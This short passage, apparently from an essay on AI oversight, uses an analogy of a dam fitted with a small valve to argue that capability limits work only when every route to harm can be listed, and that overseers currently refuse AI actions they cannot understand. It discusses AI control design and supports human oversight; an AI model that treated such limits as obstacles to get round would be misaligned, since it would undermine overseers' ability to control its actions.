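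People can understand a limit without understanding the actions inside it. The engineers could fit the dam with a valve too small to flood the valley, and let the AI choose any flow the valve allows. They would give up the ability to release more water in the rare cases when that was right. This works because a dam can flood the valley in only a few ways, and the engineers can list them all. Nobody can yet list the ways an AI that writes to the public or designs new organisms could cause harm, so refusing the actions overseers don't understand remains the only option that doesn't depend on trusting the AI.
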